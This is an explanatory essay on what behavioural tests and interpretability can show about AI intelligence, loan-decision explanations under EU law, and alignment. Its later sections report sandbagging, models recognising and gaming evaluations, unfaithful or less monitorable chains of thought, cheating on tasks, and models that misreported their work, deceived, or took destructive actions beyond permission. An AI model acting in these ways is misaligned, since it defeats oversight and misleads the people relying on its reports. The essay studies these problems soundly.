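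Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because the network stores the same information in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled" because things that ought to be independent affect one another. They predict that a large model organised this way will generalise badly where it has few training examples, since it may not apply a principle it uses elsewhere. They also expect it to be worse at inventing new things and at learning more without disturbing what it has already learned.

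This is almost a real case of what Block imagined, with two systems that match on every input and differ only inside. But neither is a lookup table, and the difference Kumar and colleagues care about would affect how the networks behave after further training. An examiner who could train copies of both networks to draw a second skull would probably notice which learned faster.

The comparison is also uneven. Picbreeder's visitors chose among slightly altered networks, so they presumably favoured those in which small changes produced attractive variations. Nobody selected the trained network for this, so it would be surprising if it did equally well. The experiment therefore proves that identical behaviour can have very different causes, but not that large language models are disorganised. For evidence about language models, Kumar and colleagues turn to behaviour. They cite two counting questions,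 each put three times to GPT-3, a model from 2020. It correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things every time, but it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals every time. The researchers accept that later models make fewer such mistakes, but say that the underlying disorganisation could remain, in which case one would have to look inside to find it.

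### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it was adding 36 and 59, and found that it split the problem in two. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 give a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

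When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But the researchers found the same two paths as before and concluded that this account was wrong. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

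The model's method is odd, but Levesque would presumably count it as addition, since it breaks the problem into parts and combines the results. It includes a small table of single-digit sums, but so does the method that children learn. The circuit also suggests which mistakes to expect. If the rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 101 instead of 92, the model would answer 105, the nearest number ending in 5, whereas a pupil who forgets to carry would write 85. An examiner who collected enough of the model's mistakes could check whether some were too high by exactly ten.

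The same study contains some evidence against Kumar and colleagues' worry. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. So the model was using one piece of arithmetic for several purposes instead of learning it separately for each. It also used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were important enough to appear in the diagrams for all three.

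These are selected successes from one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model leaves some activity unexplained, and it copies the original's attention without explaining it. Other models may add numbers differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark study three mid-sized language models and propose that the models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a version of the Clock algorithm. A helix circles as it climbs, so it could record both a number's last digit and its rough size, and the two accounts may be more similar than they look.

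### A workspace of unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of how a model organises its intermediate results in general, rather than how it does one task. The study borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a small shared space holds the information available to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by contrasting a plan you can describe with the automatic control of your posture. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

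The researchers looked for the workspace by identifying the words a model was ready to use. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the activations would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. They could then turn any set of activations into a ranked list of the words those activations make the model more likely to write. Averaging picks out words the model could use in many situations, not just those it is about to use.

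In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model wrote only the numbers, but the lists for its middle layers included "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". In other examples, the lists included words for a bug in some code or for the function of a protein that the model had seen only as a sequence of letters. When the researchers suppressed this part of the activity, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing down the steps.

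This finding is more relevant to general intelligence than a circuit for addition, because a shared store of intermediate results would be much more useful to a system that has to combine its knowledge in new ways than to one that consists of millions of narrow rules. But the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The researchers describe it as an approximate and incomplete view of whatever workspace the model has. They also point out that a transformer lacks some features of the brain's supposed workspace, such as connections that carry information back to earlier stages.

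### Could a mechanism settle the question?

Suppose the researchers are right that the model has a shared workspace. Someone who doubts that the model is intelligent can still ask why having a workspace should count. A good answer is that it lets the model use the same information for many purposes and solve problems it couldn't solve otherwise, but this answer judges the workspace by what it enables the model to do. There is no agreed list of mechanisms that make a system intelligent, and we would probably test any proposed list in the same way. A mechanism that never helped a system cope with anything new would be a poor candidate, even if it closely resembled something in the brain.

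No real system could hold Block's table, which a critic might cite as a mechanism that rules intelligence out. Researchers will instead find partial memorisation, like the direct link from Dallas to Austin. To decide how much this matters, they have to know how often the model depends on memorisation and what happens when it can't. Gilestro sensibly accepts that a particular objection to a system's mechanism can be valid, and becomes suspicious only when people use the same kind of objection to dismiss every performance. He also treats behaviour and mechanism as joint evidence for intelligence, so neither has to settle the question alone.

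Researchers also depend on behaviour to check their claims about internals. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed the circles, and Lindsey and colleagues call the effects of interventions on outputs "the most important source of validation". Millière's contrast between observing behaviour and uncovering mechanisms is therefore less sharp than it sounds. Inspection still adds knowledge, just as germs were a discovery even though doctors confirmed that they cause disease partly by seeing which patients recovered. Interventions also produce behaviour that no ordinary test could, because an examiner can't swap Texas for California inside the model by asking a question.

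Another difficulty is that more than one description may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation fits the evidence. A small invented network shows the problem. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its first neuron computes a + b. Its second computes a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first minus twice the second.

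| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | First minus second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher might say that the network counts the 1s and subtracts two if both inputs are 1. Another might say that it finds whether at least one input is 1 (the fourth column) and subtracts 1 if both are. Both descriptions fit all the weights and activations exactly, and no change to either neuron could show which is right, because the arithmetic is the same. They differ on whether the network represents a count or the fact that at least one input is 1. This is awkward for a functionalist who wants to know which internal states a system has. Judging by the argument about clocks and pizzas, similar disagreements can arise over real networks, even among people who have all the weights.

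But neither researcher thinks the tiny network stores four separate answers, and nobody in the dispute over modular addition thinks the fully trained networks rely on a table of memorised sums. The ambiguity is therefore a bigger problem for claims about exactly what a model represents than for the simpler question of whether it has memorised its answers.

### What inspection can add to a test

Evidence from inspection is most useful when a test result is ambiguous. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a pass on leaked items left only about a 53 per cent probability that a system had the ability. Suppose researchers now look inside it for a general method. Their tools are limited, so they find one in only 25 per cent of systems that have the ability, and they mistakenly report one in 2 per cent of systems that rely on a shortcut. If they find one, the odds that the system has the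 ability go up by a factor of 25/2 = 12.5, and the probability rises to about 93 per cent. If they find nothing, it falls only to about 46 per cent. With tools like these, a positive finding is strong evidence, but a failure to find a method is only a weak reason to deny that there is one. If researchers easily see patterns that aren't there, the 2 per cent figure should be higher, and a positive finding would be weaker evidence.

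A fresh set of questions might have provided equally strong evidence with less work. In the modular addition experiment, the 70 per cent of pairs that the researchers had kept back were enough to show that the network had learned more than a list of answers. Inspection has a clearer advantage when no fresh questions are available, or when the examiner doesn't know which kinds of question to ask. For instance, the network's weakness with opposite numbers follows from the Pizza algorithm, but someone who knew only that the network added correctly would have had no reason to suspect it.

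Researchers who find a possible shortcut by looking inside a model can then test for it. If the skin-lesion network's developers had looked inside and found that it responded to rulers, they could have checked their suspicion by showing it a photo of a harmless mole next to a ruler.

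## Does explaining a system's decisions require its internals?

Suppose a bank's AI system does well on every fair test, and everyone agrees that it is intelligent. A woman whose loan application it rejected still doesn't know why. She may be reassured by the test results that the system usually judges well, but she can't learn from them whether it judged her well, what she could change, or whether she has grounds for complaint. Critics of behavioural tests can accept that behaviour shows a system to be intelligent and still object that it doesn't show why the system made a particular decision, which she may be entitled to know. Whether the bank needs to know about the system's internals to explain the decision depends on the kind of explanation she wants.

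### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses an application from a woman who earns £30,000 a year. The bank could tell her what change to her application would have altered the result, what reasons the system outputs for the refusal, or what process produced it.

| Kind of explanation | What the bank might tell her | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Change of input | "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" | To submit altered applications and see the results |
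| Stated reasons | "The system wrote that your income was too low for the repayments" | The system's reply, and its chain of thought if it has one |
| Process | "The system compared the repayments with your income and refused because they came to more than a fifth of it" | The formula, for a simple scoring system; weights and activations, for a neural network |

The decision process is easy to explain if the system adds up points for income, savings and missed payments, because anyone with the formula can follow it. Explaining the process of a large neural network may be impossible at present, since researchers can trace only a small part of what one does.

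### Changing the application

The figures of £30,000 and £45,000 come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which calls the first kind of explanation counterfactual. Such an explanation states which variables' values led to a result, and which other values would have led to a different one if everything else had stayed the same.

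The bank can find such an explanation by experiment. Suppose it resubmits the application with an income of £60,000 and the system approves it. If a higher income never counts against an applicant, the limit lies between £30,000 and £60,000. The bank tries the midpoint, £45,000, and the system approves that too. The system then refuses £37,500, £41,250, £43,125 and £44,063. After these five trials the bank knows the limit to within £1,000 without having learned anything about the system's internals.

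Wachter and colleagues think an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They think none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic. They add that a layperson could hardly use a network's millions of variables, and that companies want to keep their methods secret.

Usually several changes would have reversed the decision, and the smallest isn't always the most useful. It doesn't help the applicant to learn that she would have got the loan if she were three years older. The bank can also choose which change to tell her about. If a different postcode would have been enough, the bank may prefer to talk about her income. An outside examiner could check whether the postcode mattered if she were able to submit her own altered applications.

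A counterfactual explanation can be accurate even when the decision is absurd. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. A bank with a system like that could truthfully tell an applicant that he would have got the loan if he had been born in early January. To defend the refusal, the bank would also have to show that birthdays have something to do with repaying loans. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate in credit scoring, and calls for "justifiable AI".

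Two different processes can also lead to the same counterfactual. One system might refuse the applicant because the repayments are too high for her income. Another might refuse her because her details nearly match those of a former customer who never paid. Both would approve her if she earned £45,000, the first because she could afford the repayments and the second because she would no longer resemble him. She would have much better grounds for complaint against the second. The bank could tell the systems apart by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of her street, but only if somebody suspected the match. Otherwise the bank might discover it only by inspecting the system's internals.

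### Asking for the reasons

A language model can also give reasons for its decision, but these explain the decision only if they include what influenced the model. Researchers call this property faithfulness. A model's stated reasons may not be faithful, since Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it had added 36 and 59.

Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside a model. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option D. If the model chose B the first time and D the second, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Anthropic tested two models this way in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the results of that study and extends the method to twelve models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds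 of hint. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Study | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25 per cent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic | 39 per cent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9 per cent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3 per cent |
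| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7 per cent |

DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high in the second study. Young suggests this may be because his hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and he counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement. Claude's 25 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with the newer models' scores. In Young's study, larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

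The scores also depend on how the reasoning is marked. When Young searched for key words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, 97.3 per cent of the chains of thought counted as acknowledging the expert's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on that opinion, accepted only 53.9 per cent. Presumably many chains mentioned the expert but presented the answer as the model's own conclusion.

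Some of the changed answers may have been accidental. Models switched to the target answer 186 times when Young moved it to first place without adding any text. They switched 650 times when Young told them, as a hint, that they had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement of the hint in 35.5 per cent of those cases. If 186 of the 650 switches were accidents, and none of those chains of thought mentioned the hint, the rate for the remaining cases would be about 50 per cent, which is still far too low for anyone who wants to rely on the stated reasons.

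A customer may see even less than these figures suggest, because companies often show only the final reply. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. He calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since the instructions asked the models to select an answer and didn't ask them to list everything that had influenced them. A bank that wants reasons from its system should at least ask for them, and should keep the chain of thought as well as the letter to the customer.

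Models can give unfaithful reasoning even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and argues for it differently each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer, and yes again when asked whether the second is. At least one of its arguments must be wrong, and something other than the arguments, such as a tendency to say yes, may be producing the answers. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely.

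Both methods are behavioural tests, and the bank could test its own system the same way. If the system writes that it refused the loan because of the applicant's income, the bank can raise the income and see whether the system still refuses. If it still refuses at £100,000 but approves the loan when the bank changes the postcode, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

The bank also needs a chain of thought that people can learn from. Researchers call this monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can learn what they need to know about the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra's model card calls the decrease in monitorability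 "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't show that the model would hide its reasons for refusing a loan. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning in innocent-looking text, but it still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before it writes anything. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

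### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

If a human loan officer had refused the applicant, nobody would have expected him to explain how his brain reached the decision. The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand such detail from algorithms apply a double standard. We accept a person's decision if he can explain it in terms of what he believed and wanted, and they think we should not expect more from a machine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it did. The ethicist Alex John London argued, also in 2019, that careful evidence of accuracy can likewise justify using an AI system that nobody can explain.

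London's argument is a good one for using a system, but it doesn't extend to explaining a particular decision. A trial can justify giving a drug to patients in general without explaining why it failed one of them. Similarly, a record of accurate predictions might justify the bank's use of the system without explaining the decision in the applicant's own case, which is what she wants to know about.

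Zerilli's argument is harder to answer, because people's reports of their reasons are not entirely reliable either. Young tested no people, so his results don't show that models are worse than a loan officer who has just heard an expert's opinion. The best answer is that an officer's stated reasons are useful for more than learning how he decided. His manager can question him about them, and about other applicants with similar incomes. If he says that £30,000 is too little, he is expected to refuse the next applicant on £30,000 or explain the difference. The bank can train him to ignore postcodes, and discipline or dismiss him if he doesn't. He therefore has an incentive to make his decisions fit the reasons he gives.

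A language model's reasons don't automatically come with these safeguards. People can question a model, but its answer may be new, plausible text unconnected to the earlier decision, and the reason it gives may not affect its later decisions. Developers can train it to be more consistent, but they have to check that the training changed its decisions and not just its explanations. The bank also can't hold the model responsible as it can an employee, so a person or the bank itself has to be accountable for what the model does.

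In one respect, however, machines are easier to examine. The bank can give the system the same file a thousand times with a different name, age or postcode, provided that each trial starts afresh. It can't do this with the officer, because he would notice. Counterfactual explanations may therefore be more reliable for machines than for people, even if stated reasons are less so. In both cases, it is fair to expect the bank to say what the decision depended on and defend it, but not to insist on the same kind of evidence.

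### What European law asks for

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since decided otherwise, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor.

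According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that would not be concise and intelligible. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

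Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a second right. People can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems if it has legal or similarly significant effects and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The wording seems to cover cases where a member of staff makes the final decision after seeing a score. As *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out, the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so the GDPR may take precedence when a refusal is fully automated.

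Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the group that includes credit assessment, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the later date. Even then, a private bank may not have to comply for a system that was on the market before December 2027, unless the system's design changes significantly after that.

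Neither the judgment nor Article 86 gives the applicant a right to the system's weights or a diagram of its circuits. The bank could meet much of Article 86 by telling her that the system gave her a low score, that staff normally refuse applicants with such scores, and that her income was the main factor. The judgment is more demanding, because a plausible explanation would not satisfy it if the system didn't actually apply the principles described. With a points formula, the bank can check which principles were applied. With a neural network, it would have to rely on tests with altered applications, on what researchers can find inside the network, or on both. The press release doesn't settle whether such tests alone would always be enough, so a bank that wants to be sure of complying has a good reason to choose the formula.

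## Can behavioural tests show that a system is aligned?

Before a company lets an AI system move money or change software, it needs to know how the system will behave in new situations, as well as why it made past decisions. A system is aligned if it pursues the aims and respects the limits that its developers or users intend. Behavioural tests are better at showing that a system is capable than that it is aligned, because a capable system might behave well for the examiner and differently for everyone else.

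### Pretending to be able and pretending to be good

Block noticed part of this difference in the paper that introduced the lookup-table machine. He was discussing an argument of Hilary Putnam's, who had imagined people who feel pain but never show it. One can equally imagine people who show every sign of a pain they don't feel, so a disposition to groan is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain. Block saw that only half of this argument carries over to intelligence. An intelligent machine might act stupidly because it believes that acting intelligently isn't in its interest. But it is hard to see how an unintelligent machine could perfectly pretend to be intelligent, since any system that good at pretending would seem to need intelligence to do it. (The lookup-table machine is Block's way round this, but no real examiner will meet one.)

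A pupil who can multiply may fail the multiplication exam on purpose, perhaps to stay in an easier class, but one who can't multiply won't pass just by wanting to. A high score on a well-designed test is therefore strong evidence of ability, while a low score is weaker evidence of inability.

Behaviour can misrepresent a system's aims, much as it can misrepresent whether someone is in pain. A clerk who means to steal can be honest throughout his probation if he knows when it ends. Similarly, a capable AI system with bad aims would need only to recognise a test and work out what the examiner hopes to see. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with good aims behaves well in 99 per cent of tests, and one with bad aims that recognises most tests behaves well in 90 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one good result multiplies the odds of good aims by only 1.1, while one bad result multiplies the odds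 of bad aims by ten.

Defining alignment by behaviour rather than aims doesn't help the examiner. A behaviourist might say that a system is aligned if it is disposed to behave well in every situation, and that there is no further question about what it secretly wants. That may be right, but the clerk is disposed to steal when nobody is checking, and an examiner who sees him only while she is checking has not observed that disposition.

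Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model hides what it can do. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report discusses why a model might do this, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The model might underperform to avoid doing something dishonest that the test requires, to improve its chances of release, or to reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct it to underperform. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, to decide what safeguards a model needs. If a model hides such an ability, they may release it with too few safeguards.

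### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a bank tests a payment system 300 times and it never makes an unauthorised payment. If the system fails at a rate p and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1 per cent, this is just under 5 per cent, and it is lower still for higher failure rates. The bank can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. It can't rule out a rate just below 1 per cent, which would mean nearly 10,000 unauthorised payments in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out at this confidence level is three divided by the number of runs.

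| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate left open | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001 per cent | 1 |

Similar arithmetic was reassuring about the device that added twenty ten-digit numbers. Twenty right answers were enough because the examiner only wanted to know whether it could add, and a device that gets 99 lists in 100 right can add. But rare failures matter when the question is whether a clerk is honest, because a clerk who steals on one day in 100 is a thief.

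The calculation also assumes that the trial situations are a fair sample of those the system will meet. The examiner of the adding device could draw lists at random from all possible lists, but nobody knows all the situations in which a bank might use a payment system. Three hundred variations on one scenario may reveal little about how the system would behave in another. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that a developer can't put a model in every possible environment and has to rely on more limited settings.

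Above all, the system must behave in tests as it does in use. Suppose it makes unauthorised payments in 2 per cent of real cases, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and makes none in those. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.2 per cent, and it has about a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure. If it recognised no tests, that chance would be about 0.2 per cent. With 3,000 runs the bank would expect about six failures, but would estimate the failure rate at a tenth of its true value. If the system recognised every test, the bank would never see a failure, however many tests it ran.

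### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In an early example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval task that the text it was meant to find might have been inserted as a joke or to check that it was paying attention.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in twelve models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and long programming sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody needed the answer or was only assessing the model. Their score is in effect the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model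 did best in each of the three American companies' series.

These scores measure what the models can tell when asked, not whether they wonder about it unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, provided the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The choice of transcripts also affects the scores. All the models judged real conversations with Claude to be more realistic than real conversations with other models, so a different mix of conversations could change the ranking.

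Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's figures in *EvalDetectBench*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost none to nearly the level of American models. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it does, so these counts are a lower limit. Researchers can look for unspoken awareness by probing a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied, though the models may not use this information.

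Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests of each new model, have become steadily less reassuring about this. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put that awareness into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail the card for Mythos 5.2, which gives a figure based on the model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links awareness of being tested to a definite choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. A reader most needs to know whether the model behaved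 better or worse as a result, and by how much, but as cheema complains, the card gives little idea of either.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Does recognising a test change the result?

Models have behaved differently in some experiments when they believed they were unobserved, but recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model may have one without the others. A model's recognition of a test is therefore not enough reason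 to discount the result.

One small experiment suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested can change from one version to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat, sometimes adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without the line and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent without it and 7 per cent with it, so an examiner who saw only the attempts with the line would have underestimated how often the model cheated without it by a factor of about five. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Few real tests include such a plain statement that they are tests.

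A larger study, by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found the opposite effect. They compared six models' behaviour in a test called "Respect warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

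The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. They succeeded in 46.1 per cent of attempts overall, but in 61.3 per cent when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, and in only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. Presumably some mistook the warning for a planted instruction and so ignored it, which would have been the right way to treat one. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

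Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. A model may also behave badly in a test because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has consequences, so bad conduct there doesn't prove that it would behave badly in real use. Still, models that scored higher on the test in OpenAI's study also tended to do better in real use, so the test could help a developer choose between two models, even though it gave a poor estimate of how often either would ignore a warning.

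### Looking for what a model hides

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and read its replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as a minimum, arguing in part that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if a model recognises tests and behaves differently during them, which gives auditors their clearest reason to ask for more than query access.

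Researchers could, for example, make the model less aware that it is being tested by suppressing the activations associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, according to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This suggests that the model behaved slightly better in the ordinary tests because it recognised them. But suppressing activations might also disturb something else, so researchers need to check that suppressing an unrelated pattern doesn't have the same effect.

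In 2025, Hua and colleagues tried the method on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they knew what the method should reveal. When they adjusted the model's activations, it behaved in the test as it did with real users. The method doesn't require tracing a circuit. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model as a case where this kind of simple steering worked better than more complex techniques.

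Examining a model's internals may also help to distinguish an accident from a knowing breach. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. The actions alone would fit a model that didn't realise it was overstepping, but Anthropic reports evidence from interpretability analyses that the model was aware the actions were transgressive as it took them. If that is right, teaching the model what counts as destructive would not be enough to fix the problem.

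Sandbagging has proved hard to detect even with access to a model's internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform in certain tests. The others were not trained to underperform, but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. They were included so that auditors would lose if they labelled every model a sandbagger. A second team had to work out which models were which. It had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and activations, then another 80 in which it could also train them. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had held a related exercise in which teams with different kinds of access searched a model for a hidden objective.

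The auditors misclassified most of the models in both stages. They relied heavily on reading transcripts, which made innocent models look guilty. Probes for deception gave better evidence, but the models' odd habits caused false positives. Further training worked best. A single correct example from the test was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. Some innocent models also improved, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Further training is therefore better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, but removing it may be enough for a developer to learn what a model can do.

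The auditors must be allowed to change the model's weights to use this method, but they don't need to understand what the weights do. They give the model an example and read its answers, as Vafa and colleagues did with the network that predicted orbits. In this contest, access to a system's internals helped more than knowledge of them. The results come from only ten models, including five in a practice round, and the sandbaggers had been trained to underperform. A model that chose to hold back for its own reasons might be easier to catch if it wrote those reasons down, or harder if it resisted the training.

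### Faults that behavioural tests have found

Despite these problems, behavioural tests have stopped at least one release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. However, it had also become better at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

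An examiner can find all these faults by comparing a model's actions with what it was permitted to do and what it reported doing. The tests didn't need to reveal a hidden aim, because the model misbehaved in front of the testers. Such tests can't show how many models that behave better during testing would misbehave elsewhere, but a fault found in a test is still a good reason not to release a model.

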